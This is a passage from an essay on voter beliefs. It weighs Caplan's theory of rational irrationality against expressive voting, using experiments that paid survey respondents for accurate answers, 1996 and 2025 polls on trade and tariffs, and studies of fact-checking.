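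Only two of the experiments varied the size of the payment, and Graham concluded that neither gives convincing evidence that larger payments have larger effects. One was Bullock and colleagues' second experiment. Bullock and Lenz report that larger payments generally did have larger effects in that experiment, and that $1 cut the gap by 80%. Caplan's demand curve for irrationality slopes downwards, so bias should keep falling as the price rises, and it would seem to count against his theory if larger payments didn't reduce bias further.

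The effect of payment depends on how much people enjoy their beliefs. In the earlier worked example, a voter with a strong taste for a belief would choose a bias of 0.99 when a survey paid 10 cents for accuracy and 0.9 when it paid $1. If such voters produced all of an 18-point gap, it would be 17.8 points with the smaller payment and 16.2 with the larger. Few experiments could detect that 1.6-point difference. In Prior and colleagues' pooled data, the estimated effect of payment had a standard error of 2.6 points, so chance alone would often produce a difference that large.

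These voters would not explain why a small payment removes a third of the gap. To explain that, Caplan needs people with near-neoclassical demand, who give up a biased belief for a cent or so. But if everyone were like that, the gap would disappear. The average result therefore suggests a mixture, in which a very small payment removes about a third of the gap and a dollar or two hardly changes the rest. On Caplan's diagram, with bias on the horizontal axis, the curve would start at full bias when the price is zero, drop to two-thirds almost at once, and then run nearly straight up. Cheerleaders who value the pleasure of cheering at a few cents would produce the same curve. So would a mix of people who answer carelessly and people who have honestly learned different things.

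Appeals for accuracy are a problem for any explanation based on what people lose by answering wrongly, because they lose nothing by ignoring an appeal. Three experiments compared an appeal with payment, and payment worked better in only one. People may treat a question about unemployment as an invitation to give their opinion of the president, and both methods may simply make it clear that the researchers want a number.

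Graham also checked whether the people who should respond most did so. Strong partisans should enjoy cheering more and be more inclined to reason in their party's favour. Educated people should be better at both, since they know which answer favours each party. Neither group clearly responded more. Payment and the other methods shrank the gap by 17% among people who only leaned towards a party, 27% among weak partisans and 21% among strong ones. This is weaker evidence against the two explanations than it looks, because strong partisans may also need more than a dollar to give up the pleasure of cheering. Still, neither explanation gets the support Graham had hoped to find.

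### Separating a lie from a careless guess

A payment that people know about from the start can change both how they think and what they admit. Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood, two of the researchers behind the 2004 and 2008 surveys, tried to separate these effects by keeping the payment secret until late in the task. They showed Americans a table of invented results from a study of cities that had banned people from carrying concealed guns. In one version, crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban, while swapping the column labels produced another version in which it was more likely to rise. Once participants could no longer go back to the table, some learned that they would earn 10 cents for saying correctly what it showed.

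Without payment, people on both sides of the gun debate were more accurate when the result suited them. Those who opposed concealed guns were right about welcome results 55.5% of the time and unwelcome results 41.0% of the time. Payment raised their accuracy on unwelcome results by 16 percentage points, which eliminated the gap. It came too late to affect how they read the table and did not improve their memory of the numbers, so some of them had apparently understood the unwelcome result and then denied it. Payment did not reduce the gap among people who supported concealed guns. They were about 12 points less accurate on unwelcome results without payment and 14 points less accurate with it, so they seem to have misread the table in their own favour.

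Even this design does not completely isolate misreporting. A participant who had not worked out the answer could still guess more fairly once she knew about the 10 cents. The design also works only for the first question in a survey, because participants expect to be paid after that.

Khanna and Sood then asked how convincing the study was. Among paid participants who correctly reported the result, those who disliked it rated the study more than a point lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those who liked it. Payment got participants to report the result correctly, but it did not make them accept it. A protectionist could likewise earn 10 cents by correctly reporting that a study found tariffs harmful, and still dismiss the study.

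Another way to test whether payment changes how people think is to watch where they look for answers. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, Peterson and Iyengar (2021) let participants choose a source of information before answering each question on disputed topics such as climate change, gun sales and crime by immigrants. Payment reduced the partisan gap by about a third but did not change which sources people chose. If payment had made them more objective, they should have moved towards more neutral sources. Their unchanged choices suggest that the third of the gap that disappeared was mostly misreporting.

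The other two-thirds of the gap is evidence against misreporting as a general explanation. In PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020), Peterson treats most of the gap as genuine, though he allows that it might shrink further on topics where a mistake has very serious consequences. In a summary of the study, the Polarization Research Lab says nobody knows how participants reconciled their wrong answers with ample evidence against them. They may have trusted their own party's sources and thought they had searched thoroughly. Caplan could say that this trust is itself a pleasant belief, but people would then be keeping it even when it loses them money.

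*Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* reports a stronger version of the result, which Peterson and Iyengar obtained in July 2020. This time participants lost money for wrong answers about COVID-19, but Democrats and Republicans still preferred different sources and gave different answers.

Some questions are so easy that a wrong answer must be a lie or a careless mistake. In 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which had more people. Obama's crowd was obviously larger, but Trump had claimed otherwise. According to Bullock and Lenz, 15% of Trump voters chose the smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. Respondents could answer by looking at the photographs, without searching their memory, so congenial inference can't explain the difference.

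This is the clearest evidence that some partisans say things they don't believe, which Caplan doubted they would do. But about 85% of Trump voters gave the answer that embarrassed their side, although there was no penalty for lying. A survey of registered voters in Florida also found false answers. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, many Republicans said they usually voted in person when public records showed they usually voted by post.

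For more serious falsehoods, researchers have tried giving people privacy instead of money. In a list experiment, participants see a list of statements and say only how many they believe. Half of them see one extra statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who believe it, without anyone having to say so. Adam Berinsky used this method for the false claim that Obama is a Muslim. When he asked directly, 44% of Republicans agreed with the claim, compared with an estimated 37% in the list experiment. He also offered some participants a survey five minutes shorter if they rejected the claim, and 42% of Republicans still endorsed it.

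By these measures, only a small minority of those who repeated the claim were lying. Graham's review found no evidence of misreporting in any list experiment. But a list experiment hides an answer only from other people. Someone who enjoys insulting Obama in private, as a voter might enjoy expressing a view on a secret ballot, can still count the extra statement. They may also value five minutes of their time less than the insult.

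### Betting on the economy

After Trump won the 2024 election, Republicans became much more positive about the economy and Democrats much more negative. In April and May 2025, Graham asked over 2,800 Americans to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet published, so participants could not look up the answers and had to rely on their general impression of the economy. He offered some of them $2 for a correct prediction. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that unpaid Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than unpaid Democrats. Among paid participants the difference was 0.38, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

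Graham also measured effort. Paid participants took longer and were more likely to leave the survey page, presumably to look for information. He asked everyone to write down their thoughts before predicting, and the paid participants' reasoning was no more balanced than anyone else's. According to Dolan, Graham concluded that the gap was mostly genuine.

This result counts against both theories of the gap. If people had been cheering, $2 should have made them stop. If Caplan's standby rationality were the explanation, the money should have made them think harder and become more objective, but it only did the first. As with the COVID-19 questions, Caplan can reply that the reward was too small or the time too short. The gap may also exist just because the two parties' supporters had heard different things.

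Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, came to the opposite conclusion about inflation. They asked Americans in September 2024 and March 2025 what inflation would be over the next year. Some participants received a fixed $4 a year later, while others could earn up to $10 depending on how accurate their forecast was. Rholes and Wabitsch compared the full range of forecasts from each party's supporters and found that paying for accuracy reduced the difference by about three-quarters before the election and two-thirds after it. They attribute most partisan disagreement about inflation to "cheap talk", their term for answers that people give because the answers have no consequences for them.

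| Forecast of inflation, March 2025 | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, fixed payment | 14.9% | −1.6% | 16.5 points |
| Average, payment for accuracy | 6.3% | −0.6% | 6.9 points |
| Median, fixed payment | 5.0% | 1.8% | 3.2 points |
| Median, payment for accuracy | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 points |

The median forecast moved much less than the average did. The median Democrat forecast 5% inflation without payment for accuracy and 4% with it. Much of the change in the average therefore came from a drop in extreme forecasts. Someone who types 50% may be protesting against Trump, or may not have thought about what 50% inflation would be like. Payment discourages both protest and carelessness, so the result doesn't show that people were hiding better forecasts. The gap between the medians fell by a little over a third, which is close to Graham's average for paid answers.

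Both teams recruited participants through the online platform Prolific within about two months of each other, so the type of participant is unlikely to explain why they disagree. The difference in their questions may explain it. Graham combined three statistics, and his participants' answers about inflation were less stable than their answers about growth. Rholes and Wabitsch asked only about inflation and offered more money. They also found that payment had the most effect on supporters of whichever party was out of power, Republicans before the election and Democrats after it. People seem to exaggerate bad news about a president they dislike more than good news about one they like, which fits the observation that voters can enjoy booing as much as cheering.

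### Whether insincere answers matter for votes

Malka and Adelman reject the hopeful reading of these experiments, that people who answer surveys insincerely to support their side can still vote on what they know. They consider the evidence for insincerity on divisive questions limited and ambiguous, and argue that even strong evidence would be little comfort. In their view, the beliefs people report are often "flexible and interchangeable ways of justifying" a loyalty that hardly changes, so someone who gives up one justification when paid would still vote out of the same loyalty.

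The hardest case for Malka and Adelman is the claim that Democrats stole the 2020 presidential election, which some Trump supporters may have made without believing it. Malka and Adelman see no good reason to expect these people to behave differently from true believers, because the commitment that led them to make the claim will also lead them to act. On this view, a tariff supporter who says that tariffs create jobs but privately doubts it would vote exactly like one who is convinced.

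Shanto Iyengar and colleagues observed in 2019 that people's unpaid answers about the economy predict their votes better than their paid answers do. They concluded that payment may produce only "an expensive version of cheap talk". But people who have already chosen a candidate may adjust their unpaid answers to match, in which case the answers don't explain the vote.

Graham objects that someone who doesn't believe a claim should not count as a believer just because they act like one. This matters for choosing between the two theories because, if Malka and Adelman are right, beliefs about policy do little to determine votes, as Brennan and Lomasky assume. A voter who learned the truth about tariffs would then find another reason to support them. Caplan can agree with Malka and Adelman that unpaid answers are the ones that matter in elections, but not that voters could swap one answer for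 another and still support the tariff, since in his theory they vote for it because they think it works.

### Whether money makes people think better

Caplan's theory requires people to reason better when they have more to lose from mistakes. Outside politics, the evidence for this is mixed. Bullock and colleagues cite a review by Rebecca Morton and Kenneth Williams, who argue that incentives often make errors smaller and less frequent. But Camerer and Hogarth's review found that payment most often had no effect on average performance. Payment helped mainly with tasks where more effort leads to better answers, and Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated experiment in which higher pay alone had made violations of rationality disappear. On politics, Prior and Lupia found that payment raised scores on a test of political knowledge, an effect that Bullock and colleagues describe as real but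 weak.

Critics could say that the payments in these experiments were too small. Benjamin Enke and colleagues therefore tested more than 1,200 university students in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer over a month's income for good answers. They studied four well-known errors, including being swayed by an irrelevant number and ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is. With very high pay, students spent about 40% longer on the problems but did only slightly better, or no better at all.

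The students' mistakes show that people can try hard and still fail because they don't know a better way to reason. They don't show a demand for irrationality, since the students had no emotional attachment to these answers. This makes it harder to interpret a partisan gap that survives payment. Caplan might attribute the gap to beliefs that people enjoy too much to give up for $2, but it could also come from ordinary mistakes, which people make even when the reward is a month's income.

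It also weakens one of his arguments about voters. He expects a person with the deciding vote to think harder and see that the tariff does harm. The behaviour of Enke's students suggests that such a person would think for longer, but whether they would reach the right answer depends on how difficult the economics is. Manor and Friedman both consider it difficult.

### Partisans who spend and invest

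How people spend their own money is a higher-stakes test of their beliefs than any survey. Suppose a Republican says that the economy will boom because a Republican has just become president. If he is only cheering for his party, that claim should not lead him to buy a new car. If he is rationally irrational, he should think more soberly about the economy before he takes out a car loan, because a mistake would now cost him thousands of dollars. Both theories therefore predict that partisans will talk differently after an election but spend much as they did before.

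Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber, who also worked on the payment experiments with Bullock, seemed to find the opposite in 2009. They used tax receipts from American states and found that spending rose after elections in places where the winning party was popular. Mary McGrath reanalysed the data in 2017 and traced the result mainly to unusual figures from one state in one year. She found no such pattern in more recent elections in the United States or Europe.

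Studies disagree about whether partisan optimism affects spending. Rholes and Wabitsch cite later studies by Benhabib and Spiegel (2019) and by Kamdar and Ray (2022) as evidence that it does. Atif Mian and colleagues found no effect on household spending after the elections of 2008 and 2016, although people's stated expectations changed a great deal. If most partisans don't change their spending, that is consistent with both theories, so the test can't show which is right.

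The behaviour of professional investors is harder to explain. Bullock and Lenz describe a study by Wintoki and Xi (2017) of managers of mutual funds, which pool the savings of many investors. Managers who leaned towards one party put more money into companies run by people from the same party, which shifted about 7% of their funds' assets. This lowered their returns and increased their risk, so they can't have been using better information. A fund manager decides alone and soon sees the results. Under those conditions, a cheerleader should not bet on a false belief, and Caplan's investor should have stopped believing it.

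Caplan could partly reply that most of the losses fall on the fund's customers. The managers may also have been doing favours for people they liked, without any false belief about the companies. Wintoki and Xi found less of this bias among experienced managers and at larger firms. This could be because managers become more careful when they have more to lose, or because they learn from their mistakes.

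Health decisions have direct personal consequences. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to enrol in insurance under the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health reform, and research by Masha Krupenkin suggests that parents are more willing to vaccinate their children when their own party holds the presidency. Refusing a vaccine can put a child at risk, so parents have good reason to think carefully. Neither theory predicts that politics will matter much here. Murphy's version of rational irrationality can allow for such an effect, if some parents value their political beliefs enough to accept the risk. But parents may simply trust the government more when their own party runs it, and get no pleasure from being wrong.

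## What supporters say a policy will do

The most direct way to find out whether protectionists think tariffs work is to ask them. Caplan's expressive voter should answer that a tariff makes the country poorer, while his rationally irrational voter should answer that it makes the country richer. Voters who have never thought about the question should say they don't know or give whatever answer comes to mind. Some answers will be insincere, but probably not most, since paying people for correct answers removes only about a third of the partisan gap.

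Three questions would sort supporters properly. One isn't enough, because someone who says tariffs make the country poorer may still want them for another reason.

| Supporter | Does the tariff make the country richer? | Is it worth having, all things considered? | Would you choose it if you decided alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes that the tariff works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts an economic loss for another goal | No | Yes | Yes |
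| Admits that it fails by their own standards | No | No | No |

A supporter fits Caplan's description of an expressive voter only if they answer no to all three questions. The voter who would give up $1,000 to save steelworkers' jobs answers no to the first and yes to the other two. Rationally irrational voters and people who have made an honest mistake both answer yes to all three.

### The 1996 survey

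Caplan's main evidence about what voters believe comes from the *Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy* (1996). The Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University asked 1,511 randomly selected American adults and 250 economists many of the same questions by telephone. The economists all had doctorates, worked full time as economists and specialised in domestic economic policy. The margin of error was 3 percentage points for the public and 7 for the economists.

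Interviewers read out 18 possible reasons why the economy was not doing better, and people called each one a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. They also asked whether trade agreements and corporate downsizing were good for the economy, why petrol prices had risen and how living standards were changing. In a column for Econlib, Caplan reports systematic differences between the two groups on 33 of 37 questions.

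Caplan sorts the public's errors into four biases, which he also describes in *The 4 Boneheaded Biases of Stupid Voters* (Caplan, 2007). Anti-market bias is underrating the benefits of markets, and anti-foreign bias is underrating the benefits of dealing with foreigners. Make-work bias is valuing jobs for their own sake and overlooking the gains from saving labour. Pessimistic bias is thinking the economy is doing worse than it is.

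| Bias | Answer | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-market | Petrol prices rose because oil companies wanted more profit | 73% | 8% |
| Anti-foreign | Companies sending jobs overseas are a major reason the economy isn't doing better | 68% | 6% |
| Anti-foreign | Trade agreements have cost the United States jobs | 54% | 5% |
| Make-work | Technology displacing workers is a major reason the economy isn't doing better | 46% | 2% |
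| Make-work | Recent downsizing by large corporations is bad for the economy | 59% | 16% |
| Pessimistic | Average family incomes have fallen behind the cost of living over 20 years | 70% | 22% |

These answers are evidence against the idea that protectionists know what tariffs do. If most people think that trade agreements destroy jobs, many of those who want protection probably expect it to save jobs. But the interviewers didn't ask people whether they supported tariffs, so the survey can't show that the people who blamed trade were the ones who wanted to restrict it.

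Roderick Kiewiet and Andrea Mattozzi object that Americans look fairly friendly to trade in the same survey. Asked whether trade agreements were good or bad for the economy, 55% of the public said good and 28% said bad. The average was 1.33 on a scale from 0 (bad) to 2 (good). Kiewiet and Mattozzi conclude that the public is biased only in comparison with economists, 89% of whom said good.

Caplan replies that they rely too much on one question. He points to the answers about jobs and to the General Social Survey, in which about two-thirds of Americans agree that the country should limit imports to protect its economy. In a separate 2002 survey, 50% sympathised more with people who think tariffs are necessary and 38% with those who want to eliminate them. He adds that his argument requires only that voters underrate trade, not that they reject it.

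Caplan is right that the public of the time was fairly protectionist. But the question Kiewiet and Mattozzi picked out also shows that an answer about one effect of a policy doesn't tell us what someone thinks of it overall. Since 55% called trade agreements good for the economy and 54% said they led to job losses, at least 9% must have said both. These people thought the agreements did some harm but more good.

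### Whether the economists are right

Economists' comfortable incomes explain little of their disagreement with the public. When Caplan adjusted for self-interest in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (2002), the typical gap in beliefs shrank by less than 20%, according to his Econlib column.

Caplan (2001), in *What Makes People Think like Economists?*, found that non-economists agreed more with economists if they were educated, male, secure in their jobs or enjoying rising incomes. People with high incomes did not agree more, and if anything agreed less. Conservatives were no closer to economists overall. The economists were close to the political centre, with 38% calling themselves Democrats and 20% Republicans.

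Bennett and Friedman think these tests miss the real problem, which is that economists are human beings. In their view, a doctorate makes someone an expert on what economists have written, and those writings may or may not be true of the economy. Caplan answers that this would discredit natural scientists too, because they also learn most of what they know by reading other scientists. Another critic, the philosopher Gerald Gaus, cites Philip Tetlock's research on how badly experts predict political and economic events. Caplan replies that Tetlock left out the easy questions, on which experts do much better than the public.

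Expert agreement is good evidence when it is strong and the question is fairly simple, as with the benefits of trade. Economists agree less on some of the items that matter most here. Only half said that trade agreements had created jobs, and 42% said they had made little difference. Nearly all of them therefore disagreed with laypeople who thought the agreements had reduced employment, even though they were split on the right answer.

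### How large the disagreement is

Wittman accepts that the public and economists disagree but doubts the disagreement matters much. He would worry if voters saw a problem where economists saw none, or wanted to go in the opposite direction, but not if the two only disagreed about how serious a problem was.

Caplan replies that someone who considers a problem major will want more drastic action than someone who considers it minor. Survey categories can also hide a large difference. Suppose a policy can be set anywhere from 0 to 100, with economists' preferred levels spread evenly between 30 and 80 and the public's between 40 and 100. If a pollster offers only 0 or 100, three-fifths of the economists and five-sixths of the public will choose 100. Most people in both groups give the same answer, yet the median economist wants 55 and the median member of the public wants 70.

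Caplan compared the gap between economists and otherwise similar members of the public with the gap between very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. On a scale from 0 to 2, economists and the public differed by an average of 0.52 across the 37 questions, while the two partisan groups differed by 0.30.

Some of this may come from how people use the scale. The political scientist Paul Quirk notes that the public calls almost everything important. The public rated 15 of the 18 possible problems as more serious than economists did. Government regulation was one of the 15, but it ranked sixteenth on the public's list and fifth on the economists'. Caplan agrees that this makes it hard to say who worries more about regulation. Such exaggeration can't explain the answers about petrol prices or trade and jobs, where people chose between different explanations or effects.

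### An error does not reveal its motive

Even if the economists were right about everything, the survey would show only that the public was wrong, not why. People might hold these beliefs because they enjoy them, because they have never heard the case against them (Friedman's explanation), or because they picked them up from friends without much thought.

Some of the errors don't seem very enjoyable. In his Cato Unbound essay, Caplan says that it feels better to blame foreigners for economic problems than to blame ourselves, and this is a plausible explanation for the answers about trade. It's harder to see why anyone would enjoy believing that ordinary families have been losing ground for 20 years. Perhaps believing in a general decline makes people's own disappointments easier to bear. But if a theorist can find a hidden pleasure in any belief, rational irrationality has the same problem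 as an expressive theory that can explain any vote.

People can also make the same mistake without wanting to. The interviewers asked the public what percentage of Americans were unemployed and looking for work. The rate was between 5% and 6%, but the average guess was 20.6%, and 40% of people guessed 20% or more. Someone with no idea of the rate can guess 30 points too high but not 30 points too low, because the rate can't be negative. Wild guesses therefore raise the average even if nobody has a motive to exaggerate. So ignorance alone can sometimes make voters' errors lean in one direction, which Caplan treats as a sign of irrationality.

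### What tariff supporters expected in 2025

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on most imports, and pollsters soon began asking Americans what they expected the tariffs to do. They usually reported the answers by party rather than by support for the tariffs. Party is a reasonable but imperfect substitute. In August 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 68% of Republicans and those who leaned Republican approved of the increased tariffs, while 89% of Democrats and those who leaned Democratic disapproved.

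Gallup's *Most Americans Skeptical About Benefits of Tariffs* reports on a poll from the first half of April that covered both costs and benefits.

| Expected effect of the tariffs | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices are likely | 82% | 97% |
| More manufacturing jobs are likely | 85% | 21% |
| The country gains more money than it loses in the short term | 63% | 4% |
| The country gains more money than it loses in the long run | 77% | 6% |

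At least 59% of Republicans must have expected both higher prices, the cost that economists emphasise, and a long-run gain for the country, because the shares who expected each (82% and 77%) add up to 159%. Whether or not they were right, they believed that the policy would work.

Other pollsters found a similar combination. In a HarrisX survey, 62% of Republicans expected higher consumer prices and 60% expected a short-term recession. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Trade War Keeps Cost-Conscious Americans on the Edge of Their Seats*, 64% of Republicans expected prices to rise in the short run, but only 19% thought the effect would last for years, compared with 76% of Democrats. A New Jersey Trump voter in a focus group in Navigator Research's *Three in Five Believe New Tariffs Will Increase Prices* said that some prices would go up but that companies would create more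 jobs.

Republicans were less sure about employment as a whole. *How Americans Read Tariff Policy* (Jo, 2026) reports a survey from 11 April 2025 in which 40% of Republicans expected the tariffs to raise unemployment, 34% expected them to lower it and 26% expected little change. Some of those who expected more factory jobs may have thought that other industries would lose even more. In the same survey, 68% of Republicans expected the tariffs to raise inflation. Jo also cites research on the tariffs of 2018 and 2019, which found no job growth in the newly protected industries and job losses from other countries' retaliation. So even supporters who say they would pay higher prices to save jobs may be wrong to think that tariffs save them.

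### How many admit that tariffs do harm

Asking about a policy's overall effect comes closer to identifying Caplan's expressive voter. In a Marist poll covered in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Majority Of Americans Say Trump's Tariffs Hurt Economy, Poll Shows*, 66% of Republicans said tariffs help the economy and 20% said they hurt it. In a Marquette University poll covered in WisBusiness' *Latest Marquette poll finds most respondents say tariffs hurt economy*, 58% of Republicans said tariffs help and 28% said they hurt.

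Combining these figures with Pew's gives an upper limit on the share of supporters who think tariffs are harmful. If 68% of Republicans approve of tariffs and 28% say that tariffs hurt the economy, then at most 28 out of every 68 supporters, or 41%, can hold both views. Marist's figure lowers that limit to 29%. The true share could be zero in both cases, since the 32% who didn't approve could include everyone who saw harm. The limits are approximate because the polls were taken on different dates and define Republicans slightly differently. Many of those who approve despite the harm may have another goal, in which case they wouldn't count as expressive voters in Caplan's sense.

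YouGov's *Trade and Tariffs* (2025) is more informative because YouGov asked the same 1,081 citizens about both effects and approval. In July 2025, 33% approved of Trump's recent tariffs. Only 18% said that tariffs help people in the United States more than they hurt them, while 55% said they hurt more, 16% said they do both equally and 12% weren't sure. So at least 15% of the citizens polled, or almost half of those who approved, approved without saying that tariffs help more than they hurt.

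That is a problem for Caplan's claim that protectionists sincerely think their policy makes people better off. But these supporters may not have thought tariffs were harmful, because enough people answered "both equally" or weren't sure to account for all of them. Some may be like the voters who have never asked what a tariff does. Others may approve of tariffs as a threat. In the same poll, 52% said that gaining leverage in negotiations was a major reason for Trump's tariffs, and someone who supports tariffs for that reason doesn't have to think the tariffs themselves do any good.

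The YouGov figures also suggest that pollsters can make supporters look more convinced than they are. Only 34% of Republicans told YouGov that tariffs do more to help than to hurt, about half the share who told Marist that tariffs help the economy. YouGov asked about people rather than the economy, and 35% of Republicans said "both equally" or "not sure".

### Paying more is not the same as accepting failure

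Many supporters of tariffs say they are willing to pay higher prices for them. In the Elon University Poll's *Wide majority of Americans concerned that tariffs will harm family finances*, 71% of Republicans said they would accept higher prices in the near term, compared with 13% of Democrats. *The Tough Tariff Terrain* (2025) reports a CBS News poll in which 70% of Republicans thought the public ought to put up with higher costs for the sake of Trump's trade policies. Of the 18% of citizens who told YouGov they wanted higher tariffs, 81% would still want them if they led to higher prices.

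Most of these people probably see the higher prices as an investment, although they sound as if they are knowingly accepting a loss. Elon's poll director, Jason Husser, says that Republicans are willing to pay because of the "perceived long run benefits". Pollsters often include the benefit in the question. Issues & Insights (2025) reports that 37% of Americans would support tariffs "to protect U.S. jobs" if they raised prices in stores, and 44% would oppose them to keep costs lower. Those who said yes were accepting higher prices in return for jobs.

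A pollster looking for Caplan's expressive voters would have to ask whether people would support a policy even if it had no net benefit, for example, "If tariffs cost more jobs than they saved and left the country poorer, would you still support them?" Pollsters rarely ask such questions. Stanford Public Pulse's *Basic Attitudes Toward Tariffs*, a review of 39 survey questions, includes one about whether tariffs are good policy even if they cause a recession, but that question's wording also presents tariffs as a way to help American factories.

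Some opponents of free trade do seem to have another goal. The economist Stefanie Stantcheva, who surveyed Americans about trade, concludes that support for free trade depends on compensating the people who lose from it. Caplan's Econlib column mentions a survey in which a large majority accepted free trade if the government helped displaced workers. He suspects that the wording inflated the result, because people couldn't choose help for workers without free trade. If the result is even roughly right, though, many opponents of free trade care about who loses and wouldn't change their minds on learning that the country as a whole gains.

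Elster and Landemore objected to Caplan that voters may prefer a fairer outcome to a richer one. He answered that he takes voters' basic values as given and questions only their factual beliefs.

By January 2026, 69% of Americans said that Trump's tariffs had raised the prices they paid, including majorities of both parties (YouGov, 2026). Yet in the surveys that Stanford Public Pulse reviewed, approval of the tariff increases stayed at 38% to 39% from April 2025 to January 2026. Both models allow for steady approval, but there is a simpler explanation. Most Republicans had expected prices to rise from the start and were waiting for benefits they expected later, so they had no particular reason to change their minds yet.

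The politics of tariffs has also changed since Caplan wrote. Stanford Public Pulse found more opposition than support in each of more than 20 surveys from 2025, and Jo notes that Democrats used to favour tariff protection more than Republicans did. If people simply enjoyed blaming foreigners, the two parties should not have switched positions. Any pleasure may come from agreeing with one's own side, as Clark and Lee suggested.

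### When the pollster mentions the harm

In a 1996 poll on the minimum wage, Gallup came closer to asking the question that tariff pollsters have avoided. It asked half of about a thousand people whether they favoured raising the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.15 an hour, and 81% did. It asked the other half whether they favoured raising it if that meant fewer jobs for low-paid workers, and only 40% did. Caplan takes this as evidence that people support the policy because of what they think it does. If they had already known about the job losses and hadn't cared, hearing about them should have made little difference.

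The poll is good evidence against the idea that voters know about the harm and ignore it, at least for half of the original supporters. It doesn't show that they had believed no jobs would be lost, since they may never have considered the question. It is also compatible with an expressive theory in which the pleasure of supporting a policy depends on how the policy sounds. Answering a poll changes nothing, so people can say whatever feels best, and supporting a wage rise feels less generous just after hearing that it will put poor people out of work.

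The 40% who still said yes are the most likely to be Caplan's expressive voters, but many of them may have thought higher pay for most low-paid workers was worth some lost jobs. Others may have rejected the premise. Gallup would have needed to ask them whether the rise was worth it overall.

### Beliefs as a cover for dislike

Wittman suggests that false economic beliefs may hide another motive. For example, people who dislike immigrants may say that immigration harms the economy because it sounds more respectable. If so, correcting the belief would not change the policy they prefer. A pollster might conclude that these voters expect their policy to help the economy, when their real aim is to keep immigrants out.

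Caplan doubts this is common, because he thinks people find it hard to keep hating a group without believing bad things about it. He tested the idea using the General Social Survey. On its own, a person's left-right ideology predicted how much immigration they wanted. When he added their belief about how immigration affects economic growth, the belief was a much stronger predictor. Moving from the most to the least favourable belief increased opposition to immigration by about 1.3 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.3 points for moving from the far left to the far right. Caplan writes that ideology was no longer statistically significant, but he reports a t-statistic of 3.16 for it in a footnote, above the usual threshold of about 2.

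The larger weakness is that being right-wing is a poor measure of disliking foreigners. A left-wing union member may dislike immigrants, and a right-wing employer may welcome them. Even a perfect measure of dislike would not show whether the belief or the preference came first, because someone who already wants less immigration may adopt the belief that justifies it. Caplan's and Wittman's theories both predict the strong link between belief and preference.

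### Housing and carbon taxes

Housing is a useful comparison because views about it follow party lines less closely than views about tariffs. For *The Folk Economics of Housing* (2025), Christopher Elmendorf, Clayton Nall and Stan Oklobdzija surveyed residents of American cities and suburbs. Only a minority thought that a large increase in a region's housing supply would lower prices or rents. Large majorities supported price controls and expected them to do more for affordability than allowing more building would. Most supporters of rent control therefore seem to believe that it works, unlike the expressive voter Caplan describes.

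But their beliefs about supply don't fit his rationally irrational voter either. People often gave different answers when the researchers asked again, which suggests that they had thought little about the question and had no cherished belief to protect. Their views about who was to blame for high prices, mainly developers and landlords, were much more stable. Such a voter may support rent control out of anger at landlords and not think about its effect on rents until a researcher asks.

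Most economists favour a carbon tax, but it is unpopular. Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed French people after the Yellow Vest protests, which began over fuel taxes, and found that most rejected a carbon tax whose revenue would be returned to all adults in equal payments. Respondents overestimated how much they would lose and did not expect the tax to help the environment. Opponents who think this way are voting in line with their beliefs. They may have rejected the tax because they thought it would fail, or they may have decided it would fail because they hated the idea of paying it.

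## Whether better information changes beliefs and votes

To test whether a belief affects support for a policy, an experimenter can give the facts to a randomly chosen half of the participants, then compare what the two halves believe and support.

Information changes a vote only if the voter believes it and votes on that belief. Suppose supporters of a tariff are shown evidence that it doesn't work. Those who reject the evidence fit rational irrationality, and those who accept it but still support the tariff fit expressive voting. If supporters accept the evidence and turn against the tariff, that counts against both theories, because people who simply hadn't known the facts would do the same.

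An experimenter can estimate how a belief affects votes by dividing the change in support for a policy by the change in belief. Suppose a leaflet raises the share of voters who think a tariff does harm from 20% to 40%, and support for the tariff falls from 60% to 50%. Support fell by half as much as belief rose, so about half of the people whom the leaflet convinced also stopped supporting the tariff. This works only if the leaflet affects support through that belief alone, and the estimate doesn't apply to people who weren't convinced. The experimenter also has to measure beliefs beforehand to distinguish voters whom the leaflet failed to persuade from those who already thought the tariff did harm.

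### Correcting a candidate's claims

At the 2016 Republican convention, Donald Trump described a country overrun by rising crime, although violent crime had fallen a long way since the early 1990s. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, tested how his supporters responded when they learned this. They showed news articles about the speech to two samples, of 1,203 and 2,983 Americans. Some versions included FBI figures on the fall in crime. Others added a statement by Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejecting the figures, and one also included his claim that the FBI could not be trusted.

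The table gives the results for Trump supporters in the smaller sample. Both scales run from 1 to 5, and a higher crime score means a stronger belief that crime had risen.

| What Trump supporters read | Belief about crime | Change in rating of Trump, compared with the claim alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's claim alone | 4.17 | – |
| Claim and FBI figures | 3.31 | −0.10 |
| Claim, figures and Manafort's denial | 3.62 | +0.01 |
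| Claim, figures, denial and attack on the FBI | 3.65 | −0.06 |

Trump supporters' beliefs moved a long way towards the truth, even when his campaign chairman told them not to accept the correction, but none of the changes in their opinion of Trump was statistically significant. This seems to fit what expressive voting predicts, but the experiment would probably have missed a small effect, because each estimated change in his rating has a standard error of about 0.15 points. Suppose a supporter judges Trump on ten equally important issues, one of which is crime. Correcting the supporter's belief about crime by 0.86 points would lower the overall rating by less than 0.1 points, even if the supporter took the correction fully into account.

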